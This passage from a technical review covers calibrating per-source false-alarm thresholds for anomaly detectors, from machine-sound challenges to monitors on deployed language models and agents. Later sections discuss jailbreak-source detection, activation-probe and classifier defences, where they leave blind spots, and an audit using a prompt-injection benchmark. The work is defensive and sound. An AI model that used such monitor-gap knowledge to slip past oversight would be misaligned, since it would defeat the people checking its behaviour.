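or $t = u + \beta \log (N / n\alpha)$ when $\xi = 0$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ means that the scores have an upper limit.

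Suppose a source has 1,000 calibration scores, the 950th in ascending order is $u$, and the fitted scale is 0.1. For a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is $u + 0.27$ if the shape $\xi$ is $-0.2$, $u + 0.39$ if $\xi = 0$ and $u + 0.59$ if $\xi = 0.2$. If the operator assumes an exponential tail ($\xi = 0$) and the true shape is 0.2, the false-alarm rate will be 0.28%, nearly three times the target. The 50 scores above $u$ are too few to rule this out, because the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14.

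The method assumes that scores beyond the range of the data follow the same pattern as the highest scores within it. This assumption can fail when a source mixes two conditions. If one ordinary recording in 1,000 comes from a pump during start-up and scores far above the rest, the calibration set may contain one such recording or none, and the fitted curve will not model these recordings reliably. Anomalies hidden in the calibration set do even more damage here than with z-scores, because the fit uses only the highest scores. Several high scores from one noisy afternoon also provide less information than the same number from separate days.

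A simple check is to repeat the fit with $u$ at the 90th, 95th and 97th percentiles. If the resulting thresholds differ widely, the fit is unreliable. Even when they agree, the rate is still an estimate and lacks the guarantees of the previous two methods.

### Thresholds that vary with length

Some properties that shift the scores of ordinary inputs, such as text length or motor load, vary continuously. The operator can divide the range into bins and treat each bin as a source. Janga and Zhan tested this for text length with three detectors of machine-written text, using human texts as the ordinary inputs. Two of the detectors use the probabilities or ranks that GPT-2 gives to each token, and the third, Binoculars, compares two related language models.

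The human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, and two open language models generated the machine texts. Janga and Zhan cut every text to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. Each collection had 2,000 human texts at each length, except that only 102 news articles had 200 tokens. They used a quarter of the documents for calibration and another quarter for testing. The table shows false-alarm rates with a target of 5%, and the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected when each length had its own threshold.

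| Tokens | Log-likelihood, threshold from 200 tokens | Binoculars, threshold from 200 tokens | Binoculars, one threshold for 10 to 100 tokens | Binoculars, detection rate with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 24.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 29.3% |
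| 200 | 5.8% | 6.8% | | 59.1% |

Setting a separate conformal threshold for each length brought the average false-alarm rate over 300 random divisions of the documents to between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. In a single division, the rate typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points. The 6.8% for Binoculars at 200 tokens reflects this variation, since the threshold came from texts of the same length.

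The high rates for Binoculars follow from the fact that averages over fewer tokens vary more. If the mean score is the same at all lengths, a threshold set for a rate $\alpha$ at $L_0$ tokens has, at $L$ tokens, a false-alarm rate of

$$1 - \Phi\!\left( z_{1-\alpha} \sqrt{L / L_0} \right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ its $1 - \alpha$ quantile. For a 5% rate set at 200 tokens, this gives 36% at 10 tokens. The measured 29.4% is lower because the spread of the scores grows less at short lengths than the formula assumes. A normal distribution fitted to the actual scores predicts 29%.

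The log-likelihood detector showed the opposite trend because its mean score is lower for shorter texts. Human texts averaged a log-likelihood per token of −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, and the detector flags high values. An OOD detector flags low values, so under the normal distributions that Janga and Zhan fitted, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary 200-token texts would flag about 83% of ordinary 10-token texts.

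Separate thresholds correct the false-alarm rate but can't add information that a short text lacks. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught 3.7% of machine texts, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate allowed on human texts. Janga and Zhan therefore have the system return "not enough text" at any length where the detection rate is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 30%, the detectors classify texts only at 200 tokens, and with a minimum of 80%, they classify none at all. Setting this rule requires examples of machine text, or of anomalies in OOD detection.

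Calibrating by length also doesn't remove other differences between sources. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts but only 0.8% of the news texts. An operator with ten customers and five length bins would need 50 thresholds, and certifying them all at 5% would take 2,950 inputs in total. An operator who can't collect that many has to set each threshold partly from data for other customers and length bins, which is what shrinkage does.

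The width of the bins matters too. The single Binoculars threshold for 10 to 100 tokens gave false-alarm rates from 10.6% down to 1.4%. Janga and Zhan point out that comparing each new text with the calibration texts closest to it in length, instead of using bins, loses the conformal guarantee, because the choice of calibration texts then depends on the new text. For example, the nearest neighbours of an unusually short text are nearly all longer than it, so their scores may differ systematically.

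A smooth correction for length can keep the false-alarm guarantee if the operator splits the calibration data in half. The operator uses the first half to fit the mean and standard deviation of ordinary scores as functions of length or, for instance, its logarithm. *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems* (2022) likewise gives the logarithm of a recording's duration to a network that calibrates speaker scores. The operator then uses the fitted functions to convert scores in the second half to z-scores, and sets the conformal threshold from these z-scores. The overall false-alarm rate is at most 5% on average even if the fit is poor, but the rate at each length is close to 5% only if the fit is good.

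The table summarises the choices for one source. Several numbers appear where the data needed depend on the target rate.

| Method | Assumption | Ordinary inputs needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score with common cut-off | Scores have the same shape in every source | About 50 | Sources with equal cut-offs have different false-alarm rates on new data |
| Empirical quantile | New inputs resemble the calibration set | Several hundred for 5% | Threshold moves a lot when a few inputs change |
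| Conformal p-value | Calibration and new scores are exchangeable | At least 19 for 5%, 99 for 1%, 999 for 0.1% | More than 5% of new ordinary inputs have p-values of 0.05 or less |
| Certified threshold, 95% confidence | Independent inputs from an unchanged source | At least 59 for 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% | False-alarm rate on new data is clearly above the certified limit |
| Extreme-value fit | Tail keeps its shape beyond the data | About 1,000, with 50 or more in the tail | Threshold changes with the level $u$ |
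| Threshold by length | Scores are similar within each bin, or the fitted trend is right | As above, for every bin | Short and long inputs in one bin have different false-alarm rates |

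## Calibrating sources that are small, unlabelled or new

Setting a separate threshold for a source at a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 ordinary inputs from it, and the operator must know which source each new input comes from. A factory that has just changed a motor's load may have only ten recordings of the new condition and no signal showing when the load changes. A new customer has no past requests. In these cases the threshold must come partly or wholly from other sources, so its false-alarm rate depends on how closely those sources resemble the one being calibrated.

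### The DCASE machine-sound task

Task 2 of the yearly DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) challenge asks teams to detect faulty machines by their sound. According to *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025), teams get 990 normal clips from one condition and 10 from another for each type of machine. The conditions may differ in speed, load, microphone position or background noise. The 200 test clips come from both conditions, and teams must use a single threshold for all of them without knowing which condition each clip comes from. The final evaluation uses machine types that are not in the development data, so teams can't tune their systems on known faults.

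DCASE calls the two conditions the source domain and the target domain. Both are sources as the previous sections use the term, so below we call them the large source and the small source.

The official score is the harmonic mean, over all machine types, of the AUROC for each source and a partial AUROC limited to false-alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC for a source compares its ordinary clips with the anomalies from both sources, so calibrating by source can change this AUROC even though the order of scores within each source stays the same.

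Suppose ordinary clips score 0 on average in the large source and 1.5 in the small one. In each source, anomalies score 1 higher on average than ordinary clips. All standard deviations are 1, and half the anomalies come from each source. The AUROC within each source is 76%, but by the DCASE definition it is 86% for the large source and 56% for the small one, because many anomalies from the large source score lower than ordinary clips from the small one. Putting both sources on a common scale brings both figures to 76% and raises their harmonic mean from 68% to 76%.

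Real gaps can be larger. Nishida and colleagues report that a simple autoencoder scored 71.0% on the large source of fan recordings but 38.8% on the small one, which is worse than guessing.

The 2026 task keeps the 990 and 10 clips, the hidden conditions and the single threshold. It adds a second microphone further from the machine, which picks up relatively more background noise (Nishida, Harada et al., 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*). The best system scored 70.24 and the autoencoder 59.80 (DCASE, 2026).

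The official score involves no threshold, but teams also submit a decision for each clip. Teams that ranked sounds well often failed to find a usable threshold. The systems ranked 29th and 32nd flagged every clip of all five machine types. The system ranked 131st caught no anomalies in three types and about 3% in the other two. Even the winning system flagged about 65% of the ordinary clips in one type (a blower and dust collector), judging by its precision of 60.6%, though it caught every anomaly there.

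### Shrinkage towards the pooled scores

Ten clips are too few to set a 5% threshold on their own, so shrinkage supplements them with data from other sources. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Mkrtchian, 2026) applies shrinkage to quantile maps, which convert a score into a rank between 0 and 1, roughly the share of ordinary scores below it.

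The operator builds one map, $\hat{c}_k$, from the $n$ ordinary scores of source $k$ and another, $\hat{c}_{\text{pool}}$, from the scores of all sources together. The shrunken map is

$$c_k(s) = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\hat{c}_k(s) + \frac{m}{n+m}\,\hat{c}_{\text{pool}}(s) .$$

The operator chooses $m$, which acts like a number of extra clips borrowed from the pool. Suppose a new clip scores just below the highest of the ten clips from the small source, so its own rank is 0.90. In the pool its rank is 0.995. With $m = 30$, the small source's map has a weight of 10/40 and the pooled map 30/40, so the result is

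$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.995 = 0.971 .$$

This clip raises an alarm if the threshold is a rank of 0.95, although it would pass if ranked by its own source's map alone. Any $m$ above about 11 would have the same effect. The choice of $m$ therefore matters a great deal for the small source but hardly at all for the large one, where $m = 30$ gives the pool a weight of only 3%.

In the DCASE task, 99% of the pool comes from the large source, so shrinkage treats the small source more like the large one. An operator with many sources can keep the large ones from dominating the pool by giving every source the same total weight.

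Many sources also help in choosing $m$. For estimating a source's mean score, a standard result for normal distributions gives

$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores within a source and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true means across sources. For the healthy pumps in the earlier example, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.05, so $m$ is 16. With ten recordings from a new pump, the pump's own mean gets a weight of 38%. Its typical error would be 0.063 if the operator used it alone and 0.05 if the operator used the mean of all pumps instead. The mixture has an error of 0.039. In the example of sources A, B and C, the means differ much more ($\tau$ is about 0.45), so $m$ is only 0.2 and ten inputs are enough to rely almost entirely on the source's own mean. Two sources, as in DCASE, are too few to estimate $\tau$ with any confidence.

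Mixing the maps gives up the conformal guarantee. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) keeps the guarantee by applying shrinkage earlier. For a person with some past measurements, it uses other people's data to improve the estimate of that person's mean, then applies the ordinary conformal method with that estimate. This can narrow the range of expected values without affecting its validity, but a source still needs at least 19 inputs of its own for a 5% rate.

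### Guessing the source of an unlabelled input

Separate maps are of little use if the detector doesn't know which one applies. Soft assignment uses all of them and gives more weight to sources with training examples close to the new input. If $d_k$ is the distance to the nearest example from source $k$, the weight of that source is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-d_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j / T}} ,$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest source. Mkrtchian sets it to the median distance between a training clip and its nearest neighbours.

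Suppose $T$ is 0.10 and a clip lies 0.10 from the nearest clip of the small source and 0.20 from the nearest clip of the large one. The weights are then 73% for the small source and 27% for the large one. If the two shrunken maps give ranks of 0.971 and 0.996, the final score is $0.73 \times 0.971 + 0.27 \times 0.996 = 0.978$. Hard assignment would use only the map of the nearer source, which gives 0.971.

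The method tends to favour the large source. Distances to sparse references are larger, so an ordinary clip from the small source may lie closer to one of the large source's 990 clips than to any of the small source's 10. Mkrtchian found that assignment was right for all ordinary test clips from one machine, for 85% from another and for 51% to 54% from three others, which is close to guessing. Calibration had almost no effect on those three machines, presumably because sources that sound alike get similar scores. A wrong assignment matters most when the two sources are hard to tell apart but still need different thresholds. An anomaly can also move an input closer to the source with the looser threshold. The same risk applies to any group that software infers from content.

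### Dividing distances by the local spacing

Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, avoid source labels altogether. They divide the distance between a new input and a reference example by the typical spacing around that example. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the $K$ nearest neighbours of reference $y$, and $D$ is the distance, the score is

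$$s(x) = \min_y \frac{D(x, y)}{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} D(y, y_i)} .$$

The software measures the spacing around each reference as the sum of its neighbour distances, which differs from the average only by a constant factor. It computes these spacings in advance. For each new input, it divides the distance to every reference by that reference's spacing and takes the smallest result.

If the spacing is 0.02 in the large source and 0.05 in the small one, dividing distance by spacing gives ordinary clips at those distances a score of 1. An anomaly at a distance of 0.10 from the large source gets 5. On the raw distances, a threshold of 0.04 would have flagged ordinary clips from the small source. After the division, a single threshold is more likely to suit both sources.

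The method fails when the neighbours of a reference lie outside its cluster. Suppose the ten clips of the small source are 0.05 apart and all other clips are 0.5 away. With $K = 2$, the spacing around each is 0.05, so an anomaly at a distance of 0.20 scores 4. With $K = 16$, only nine neighbours can come from the small source, and the other seven lie 0.5 away. The average spacing rises to 0.25 and the anomaly's score falls to 0.8, below the score of an ordinary clip from the large source.

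*Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) calls this crossing of a cluster's boundary a cluster exit. Its method detects the exit by dividing each neighbour's distance by the next neighbour's. Within a cluster the distances grow smoothly, so the ratios are close to 1. At the boundary in the example, the ratio is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The method smooths the ratios, looks for a sharp drop and ignores the neighbours beyond it. In very sparse regions it falls back on two neighbours.

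The tests used five audio networks and five years of DCASE data. The average score was 62.9% without normalisation and 65.9% with two neighbours. Performance generally fell as the number of neighbours, $K$, rose above two, until the benefit had almost vanished. Detecting cluster exits prevented most of this decline, but raised the best average by only 0.19 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.35). With the normalisation strength also tuned, the gain shrank to 0.07 points and the interval included zero. An operator can therefore get nearly all of the benefit by using one or two neighbours.

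### The DACo study

Mkrtchian's Domain-Aware Calibration (DACo) combines shrinkage and soft assignment. The study is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. Its main tests use the 2025 DCASE data, with seven machine types for development and eight others for evaluation. An existing audio network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the basic score is the distance to the nearest training clip. DACo then applies the quantile maps. It scores each training clip against only the other training clips, so that no clip is compared with itself.

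On the seven development machines, the average AUROC was 70.8% for the large source and 57.0% for the small one, a gap of 13.8 points. As $m$ fell from 300 to 0, the gap shrank steadily and ended at −1.2 points, in favour of the small source. Individual machines still had large gaps, but these went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average. The mean absolute gap per machine fell only from 15.1 to 14.0 points.

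The toy car was mainly responsible. Calibration raised the AUROC for its small source from 59.0% to 84.5% but cut it for the large source from 75.8% to 35.2%. The ten clips from the small source scored so high that only 6% of the car's anomalies exceeded the highest of them, although 99% exceeded the 90th percentile of the large source. Anomalies assigned to the small source therefore got middling ranks, below those of many ordinary clips from the large source. Knowing every clip's source perfectly would not have prevented this. Shrinkage limits such damage. With $m = 30$, an anomaly ranked at 0.50 within its own source and 0.995 in the pooled data would get a final rank of 0.87.

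Mkrtchian also measured false-alarm rates at a threshold meant to give 10%. Across all 15 machines, the average difference between the two sources' rates fell from 31 to 16 percentage points, but on the seven development machines alone it rose, again because of the toy car. The actual false-alarm rate was about 21%, twice the intended rate. With a difference of 16 percentage points, the rate could be 13% in one source and 29% in the other.

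Mkrtchian attributes the excess to differences between the training and test recordings, which break exchangeability. Having only ten clips is a further weakness, because their highest score has a rank of 10/11, or 0.91, and DACo uses a formula to assign higher ranks. Without shrinkage, a score must exceed the highest of the ten by about 80% of the distance between their median and maximum to reach a rank of 0.95. A 5% threshold for the small source therefore depends largely on a guess about the shape of its tail.

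The table shows official scores for 2025. Both DACo rows use $m = 0$, which means no shrinkage.

| Method | Development machines | Evaluation machines |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest clip | 58.73 | 55.83 |
| Z-scores by source | 58.55 | 58.71 |
| DACo | 56.29 | 59.34 |
| Local-density normalisation, one neighbour | 56.47 | 61.04 |
| DACo on top of local-density normalisation | 56.56 | 61.05 |
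| Local-density normalisation by subtraction, 16 neighbours | 50.39 | 49.68 |

DACo raised the score by 3.5 points on the evaluation machines but lowered it by 2.4 on the development machines. Adding it to local-density normalisation brought no improvement. The best combination would have come fourth among the 35 teams in the 2025 challenge, though Mkrtchian computed its score afterwards, when the labels were public. More shrinkage generally raised the score on the development machines and lowered it on the evaluation machines, so the study is stronger evidence for calibration by source than for shrinkage.

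This reversal makes it hard to choose a method in advance. Mkrtchian proposes holding out half of the ordinary clips from each source, calibrating on the rest and measuring how far apart the two sources' held-out scores lie. This criterion needs no anomalies. Across 45 variants, ranking by the criterion had a correlation of 0.91 with ranking by evaluation score, compared with 0.06 for ranking by development score. But a method can balance two sources perfectly and detect no anomalies, as the last row of the table nearly does. After the criterion picked such a variant in one test, Mkrtchian added a rule that first excludes the tenth of the variants that perform worst on the development machines.

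Mkrtchian repeated the study on data from 2023 and 2024, with these evaluation scores:

| Choice of method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest clip | 57.95 | 57.64 | 55.83 |
| DACo without shrinkage | 63.68 | 57.69 | 59.34 |
| Best on development machines | 62.23 | 57.64 | 55.83 |
| Chosen by the criterion, after the exclusion | 63.52 | 56.29 | 61.05 |
| Best in hindsight | 64.14 | 60.11 | 61.05 |

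DACo helped considerably in two years and made no difference in the other. The criterion's correlation with the evaluation score was 0.54 in 2023, −0.10 in 2024 and 0.81 in 2025, now with 51 variants. Many variants are near copies of one another, and after Mkrtchian allowed for this, only the 2025 result remained statistically significant. Mkrtchian concludes that the fixed version without shrinkage is safer when nothing is known about the new data. Local-density normalisation with one neighbour was more consistent, improving on the plain distance by 4.6, 1.5 and 5.2 points in the three years.

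For a stricter test, Mkrtchian committed on 3 July 2026 to a variant for the 2026 data and promised to report its score whatever the outcome. The recordings and the leaderboard were already public, but the labels of the individual clips were not. The variant divides each source's scores by a median for that source instead of using quantile maps. No result seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

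### A threshold for a source without data

With no inputs from a source, the operator can only choose a threshold to suit a typical new source. The pooled threshold is instead set for the current mix of traffic, because it weights known sources by their traffic. In the three-source example, the pooled threshold of 1.45 flags 5% of all ordinary inputs, but the unweighted average of the three sources' false-alarm rates is 14%. If a new source is equally likely to resemble A, B or C, its expected false-alarm rate is also 14%. Raising the threshold to 1.61 would reduce that to 5%.

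Hierarchical conformal prediction adds a guarantee to this idea. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for prediction in general, but it also applies to OOD scores. With $K$ known sources, each source gets a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, split equally among its calibration scores. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinitely high score that represents the new source. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it.

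The number of sources now limits the threshold as the number of inputs did within one source, so even a million inputs from three sources would give an infinite threshold. With 18 sources, the known scores have only 94.7% of the weight, so the threshold is still infinite. With 19, it is the highest score from any source. With 39, the known sources have an average false-alarm rate of 2.6% at the threshold, and with 100, about 4%.

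The proof requires the new source to be exchangeable with the known ones, as if all of them were random draws from the same population. The DCASE task has one large source, which gives no basis for assuming this. The guarantee also holds only on average over new sources. In the example, a threshold of 1.61 would still flag 15% of the ordinary inputs from a source like B.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes a simpler method that draws one input at random from each known source and uses their scores as an ordinary calibration set. This method is also valid, but its threshold can vary greatly between draws because it discards most of the data.

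A few inputs from the new source can improve the threshold considerably. Mallick and colleagues propose using half of them to estimate the source's score level and adjust for it. They make the same adjustment in the known sources, so that the scores are comparable. The remaining inputs from the new source join the calibration set. Because the new source has fewer inputs than the known ones, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen known source and counts the missing inputs as infinitely high scores. The guarantee still holds, provided a source's size is unrelated to its scores. This condition would fail if heavy users write differently from occasional ones.

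Subtracting a source's mean score can improve detection considerably when sources differ mainly in their average score. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each source, and the sources' means have a standard deviation of 0.45. If both distributions are normal and many sources are known, a threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs from a new source without data lies 0.81 above the overall mean. It catches only 33% of anomalies that score on average three standard deviations (0.6) above their source's mean. If the operator subtracts the mean of the source's first five inputs, the threshold for the difference is 0.36 and the detection rate rises to 86%. Knowing the source's mean exactly would raise the rate only to 91%.

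### Recognising that a source is new

If inputs carry no source label, the operator may not notice that a new source has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, study this problem for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model produce harmful answers. Each attack method counts as a source. All the prompts in their streams are attacks, and the detector must tell whether the prompts come from an unknown method.

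For each known source, they compute how far a prompt lies from that source's centre and turn the distance into a conformal p-value. A prompt from one known source will usually have a low p-value against the others, so one low value proves nothing. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if every known source is a poor match. For a single input, this means using the highest of the p-values:

$$p(x) = \max_k p_k(x) .$$

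If the input comes from known source $j$, this value is at most 0.05 only when $p_j$ is too, which happens at most 5% of the time. The rule therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every known source without any labels. It needs a separate score for each source, such as the distance from that source's centre. With one shared score, the rule is equivalent to applying the highest known threshold to every input. In the three-source example that threshold is 1.73, which would miss nearly every anomaly from C.

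For each known source, Qian and colleagues average $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts. They raise an alarm only when the lowest of these averages stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. A mixture of two known sources can cause a false alarm because neither source fits all ten prompts, so operators should keep different users' streams separate.

In each of 330 runs, they held out one of eleven attack methods, fitted and calibrated the detector on the others, and chose the threshold using known sources only. They then tested it on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway. The ten-prompt version detected 45.8% of these switches. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but an old source affects its results for longer, compared with 12 new prompts for the ten-prompt version. Neither version raised a false alarm in 1,835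 streams from a single known source, and each did so in under 1% of streams that switched between known sources.

Most of the missed methods resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the distance from the nearest known source. Such misses are serious for jailbreaks, because a slightly altered attack is still an attack. They matter less for choosing a threshold, since a known source's threshold will probably work well for a new source that closely resembles it.

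### Choosing a fallback

Qian and colleagues send the stream to a stricter review after an alarm, but don't compare thresholds for new sources. The table uses the three-source example and assumes that the new source resembles A, B or C, and that anomalies score three standard deviations above that source's mean. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate.

| Threshold for the new source | If it resembles A | If it resembles B | If it resembles C |
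|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (1.45) | 1%, 77% | 40%, over 99% | almost 0, almost 0 |
| Strictest known, i.e. lowest (0.66) | 95%, almost 100% | almost 100%, almost 100% | 5%, 91% |
| Loosest known, i.e. highest (1.73) | almost 0, 26% | 5%, 91% | almost 0, almost 0 |

On a new source, the pooled threshold can produce too many misses or too many false alarms. The strictest threshold among the known sources protects against misses if the new source scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known source. However, it can flag nearly every input, in which case the system effectively reviews everything without reporting it.

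When a system abstains on a new source, it makes no automatic decisions about that source's inputs and either sends them to a person or withholds the model's answers. Human review also identifies ordinary inputs that the operator can use to set the source's own threshold. With 19 of these inputs, the operator can set a conformal threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and with 59, a certified one. If 20 new sources arrive each day, however, 59 reviews per source come to 1,180 a day.

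An operator can compare fallbacks on existing data by treating each known source in turn as new. In the example, when B is left out, the pooled threshold from A and C is 1.32 and flags 66% of B's ordinary inputs. When A or C is left out, the pooled threshold flags practically none of the held-out source's inputs. The pooled threshold is therefore unsafe for new sources here, but it would be a reasonable start if 30 held-out sources all had flag rates between 3% and 8%. The number of sources also limits this test, since each provides only one result.

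### A new user with no history

The company that sells access to a language model and watches for unusual requests has 200 established customers when a new one signs up. That is enough known sources for hierarchical conformal prediction to give a usable starting threshold, at which the established customers' false-alarm rates average about 4.5%.

The calibration scores should come from each established customer's first requests, because new customers often begin with short tests that may score differently from their later routine work. Using first requests makes a new customer more plausibly exchangeable with the established ones. Customers who sign up this month may still differ from those who signed up two years ago, so the held-out test should use the customers who joined most recently.

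After ten requests, the company can use five of them to estimate the customer's own level, as Mallick and colleagues do, or shrink the customer's mean towards the mean of all customers. If the first ten requests don't resemble those of any known customer, the account should go to review, because a threshold based on other customers then has little support. After 59 checked requests, the company can certify a threshold for the customer.

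The early stage is also the easiest to exploit. Someone who opens an account to misuse it may send unusual requests from the first day, and the adjustment would make these the norm for that account. So only requests that a person has checked should count towards the customer's own level. If the company can't check them, it should keep the starting threshold, which an attacker can't change by sending odd requests. An attacker can still open a new account whenever an old one gets a stricter threshold, so the starting threshold should not be looser than the company would accept for a permanent customer.

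## Running per-source thresholds on a deployed model

A per-source threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate on calibration data and still fail in use. It may apply to single steps when reviewers deal with whole tasks, or raise more alarms than they can read. Scores also shift as machines, users and models change.

### What one alarm covers

The false-alarm rate should refer to whatever costs one review. Suppose a language-model agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) takes ten steps per task, and any alarm stops the task until a person has looked at it. If each of $n$ ordinary steps raises an alarm with probability $r$, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate per task is

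$$1 - (1 - r)^n .$$

A rate of 5% per step becomes 22.6% per task over five steps, 40.1% over ten, and 64.2% over twenty (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

An operator can't work out the alarm rate per task from the rate per step alone, because steps in one task are rarely independent. With ten steps per task and a 5% alarm rate per step, the share of tasks with at least one alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if alarms always occur at all ten steps or at none, to 50%, if no task has more than one alarm.

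The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, using the highest score in each ordinary task as one calibration score. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) does this for streams of web requests, to detect groups of software agents that probe a service together while each appears harmless. It takes the highest score in each of 299 harmless streams and sets the threshold at the third highest of these values. A new harmless stream then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, if it is exchangeable with the others.

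This rate holds only for tasks of similar length. A threshold with a 5% rate over ten independent steps has a rate of 0.51% per step, which gives 18.5% over 40 steps. Long tasks therefore need their own thresholds, just as long texts do. Each task counts as one calibration input, so certifying a 5% rate takes 59 ordinary tasks, however many steps each has.

A pump that sends a clip every ten seconds produces 8,640 clips a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate per clip would mean 432 false alarms a day from a healthy pump. If a technician would inspect the pump at most once a day, it is better to measure the false-alarm rate per day than per clip.

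### The daily workload

Suppose a monitor receives a million inputs a day, of which 0.1% are OOD. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 800 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are real. Reviewing every alarm for two minutes would take about 360 hours a day, which is full-time work for 45 people on eight-hour shifts.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 ordinary inputs from each source, and the stricter threshold would usually catch fewer anomalies. The best starting point is therefore the number of alarms staff can review. If they can handle 500 false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.05%.

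Screening in two stages makes low false-alarm rates easier to reach. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute probe that screens all traffic using the activations of its model Claude and forwards suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. If such a probe forwarded 5% of ordinary inputs and the classifier flagged 1% of those, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.05%. But the classifier never receives the inputs that the probe doesn't forward. If the probe's threshold is too high for one source, anomalies from that source go undetected, so the probe needs a per-source audit too.

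### Limiting the share of false alarms in a batch

When reviewers receive alarms in batches, for example once an hour, an operator can control the false discovery rate, as Sun, Sun and Zhao's method does with side information. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs no such information. For a batch of $m$ inputs and a target share $q$, it sorts the conformal p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which

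$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m} ,$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest p-value. The $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values then raise alarms.

For a batch of 1,000 recordings and a target of 10%, the limit for the $k$-th lowest p-value is $0.0001k$. If the 20th lowest is 0.002 and every later one is above its limit, the procedure flags 20 recordings. If nearly all 1,000 are ordinary, about two will have p-values of 0.002 or less by chance, which is 10% of the alarms. The cut-off is looser when a batch contains many clear anomalies. If a batch contains no anomalies, the chance of any alarm is at most 10%.

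All p-values from one source share a calibration set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within the target, on average over calibration sets. They also show that Fisher's test, another common method, can exceed its target false-alarm rate. This test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomaly. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, the false-alarm rate is 20.5% when the target is 5%. If the calibration scores happen to be slightly low, all the p-values in the batch are too low together, and these errors add up in the sum. An operator who tests batches for drift should therefore calibrate the test on whole batches of ordinary inputs.

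Batches can include several sources if the operator computes each p-value within its own source, but this works poorly for small sources. With 99 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which meets the limit in the example only if the batch has at least 100 alarms. Even an extreme anomaly from that source would normally go undetected, so its own fixed threshold works better. An overall false discovery rate of 10% also does not guarantee 10% in every source, so the operator still has to count false alarms by source.

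### Thresholds on real traffic

Calibration inputs collected before launch may differ from what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's activations to find jailbreaks, set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection. The rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but was higher on real users' prompts, because Dolly prompts get lower scores and the threshold was therefore too low for real users. Thresholds transferred better, though still imperfectly, between two collections of real users' prompts. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate closer to 5%, but detection remained uneven across types of attack.

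Laboratories publish few figures on how their monitors behave in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on its jailbreak defence, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the previous system caused no statistically significant rise in refusals on traffic from Free and Pro users. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding tasks, rather than on customer traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

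None of these figures is broken down by user group. An overall rate of 0.05% could mean a rate of 0.05% for everyone, or 5% for a group that sends 1% of the traffic and zero for everyone else.

### An audit of monitors for agents

Gao's paper audits how well certified thresholds hold on new data, for monitors that predict an event from a language model's activations. It covers four settings. In one, the monitor detects high-stakes requests, and in another it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The other two involve agents. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its tool results, and ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that operate business software in a browser.

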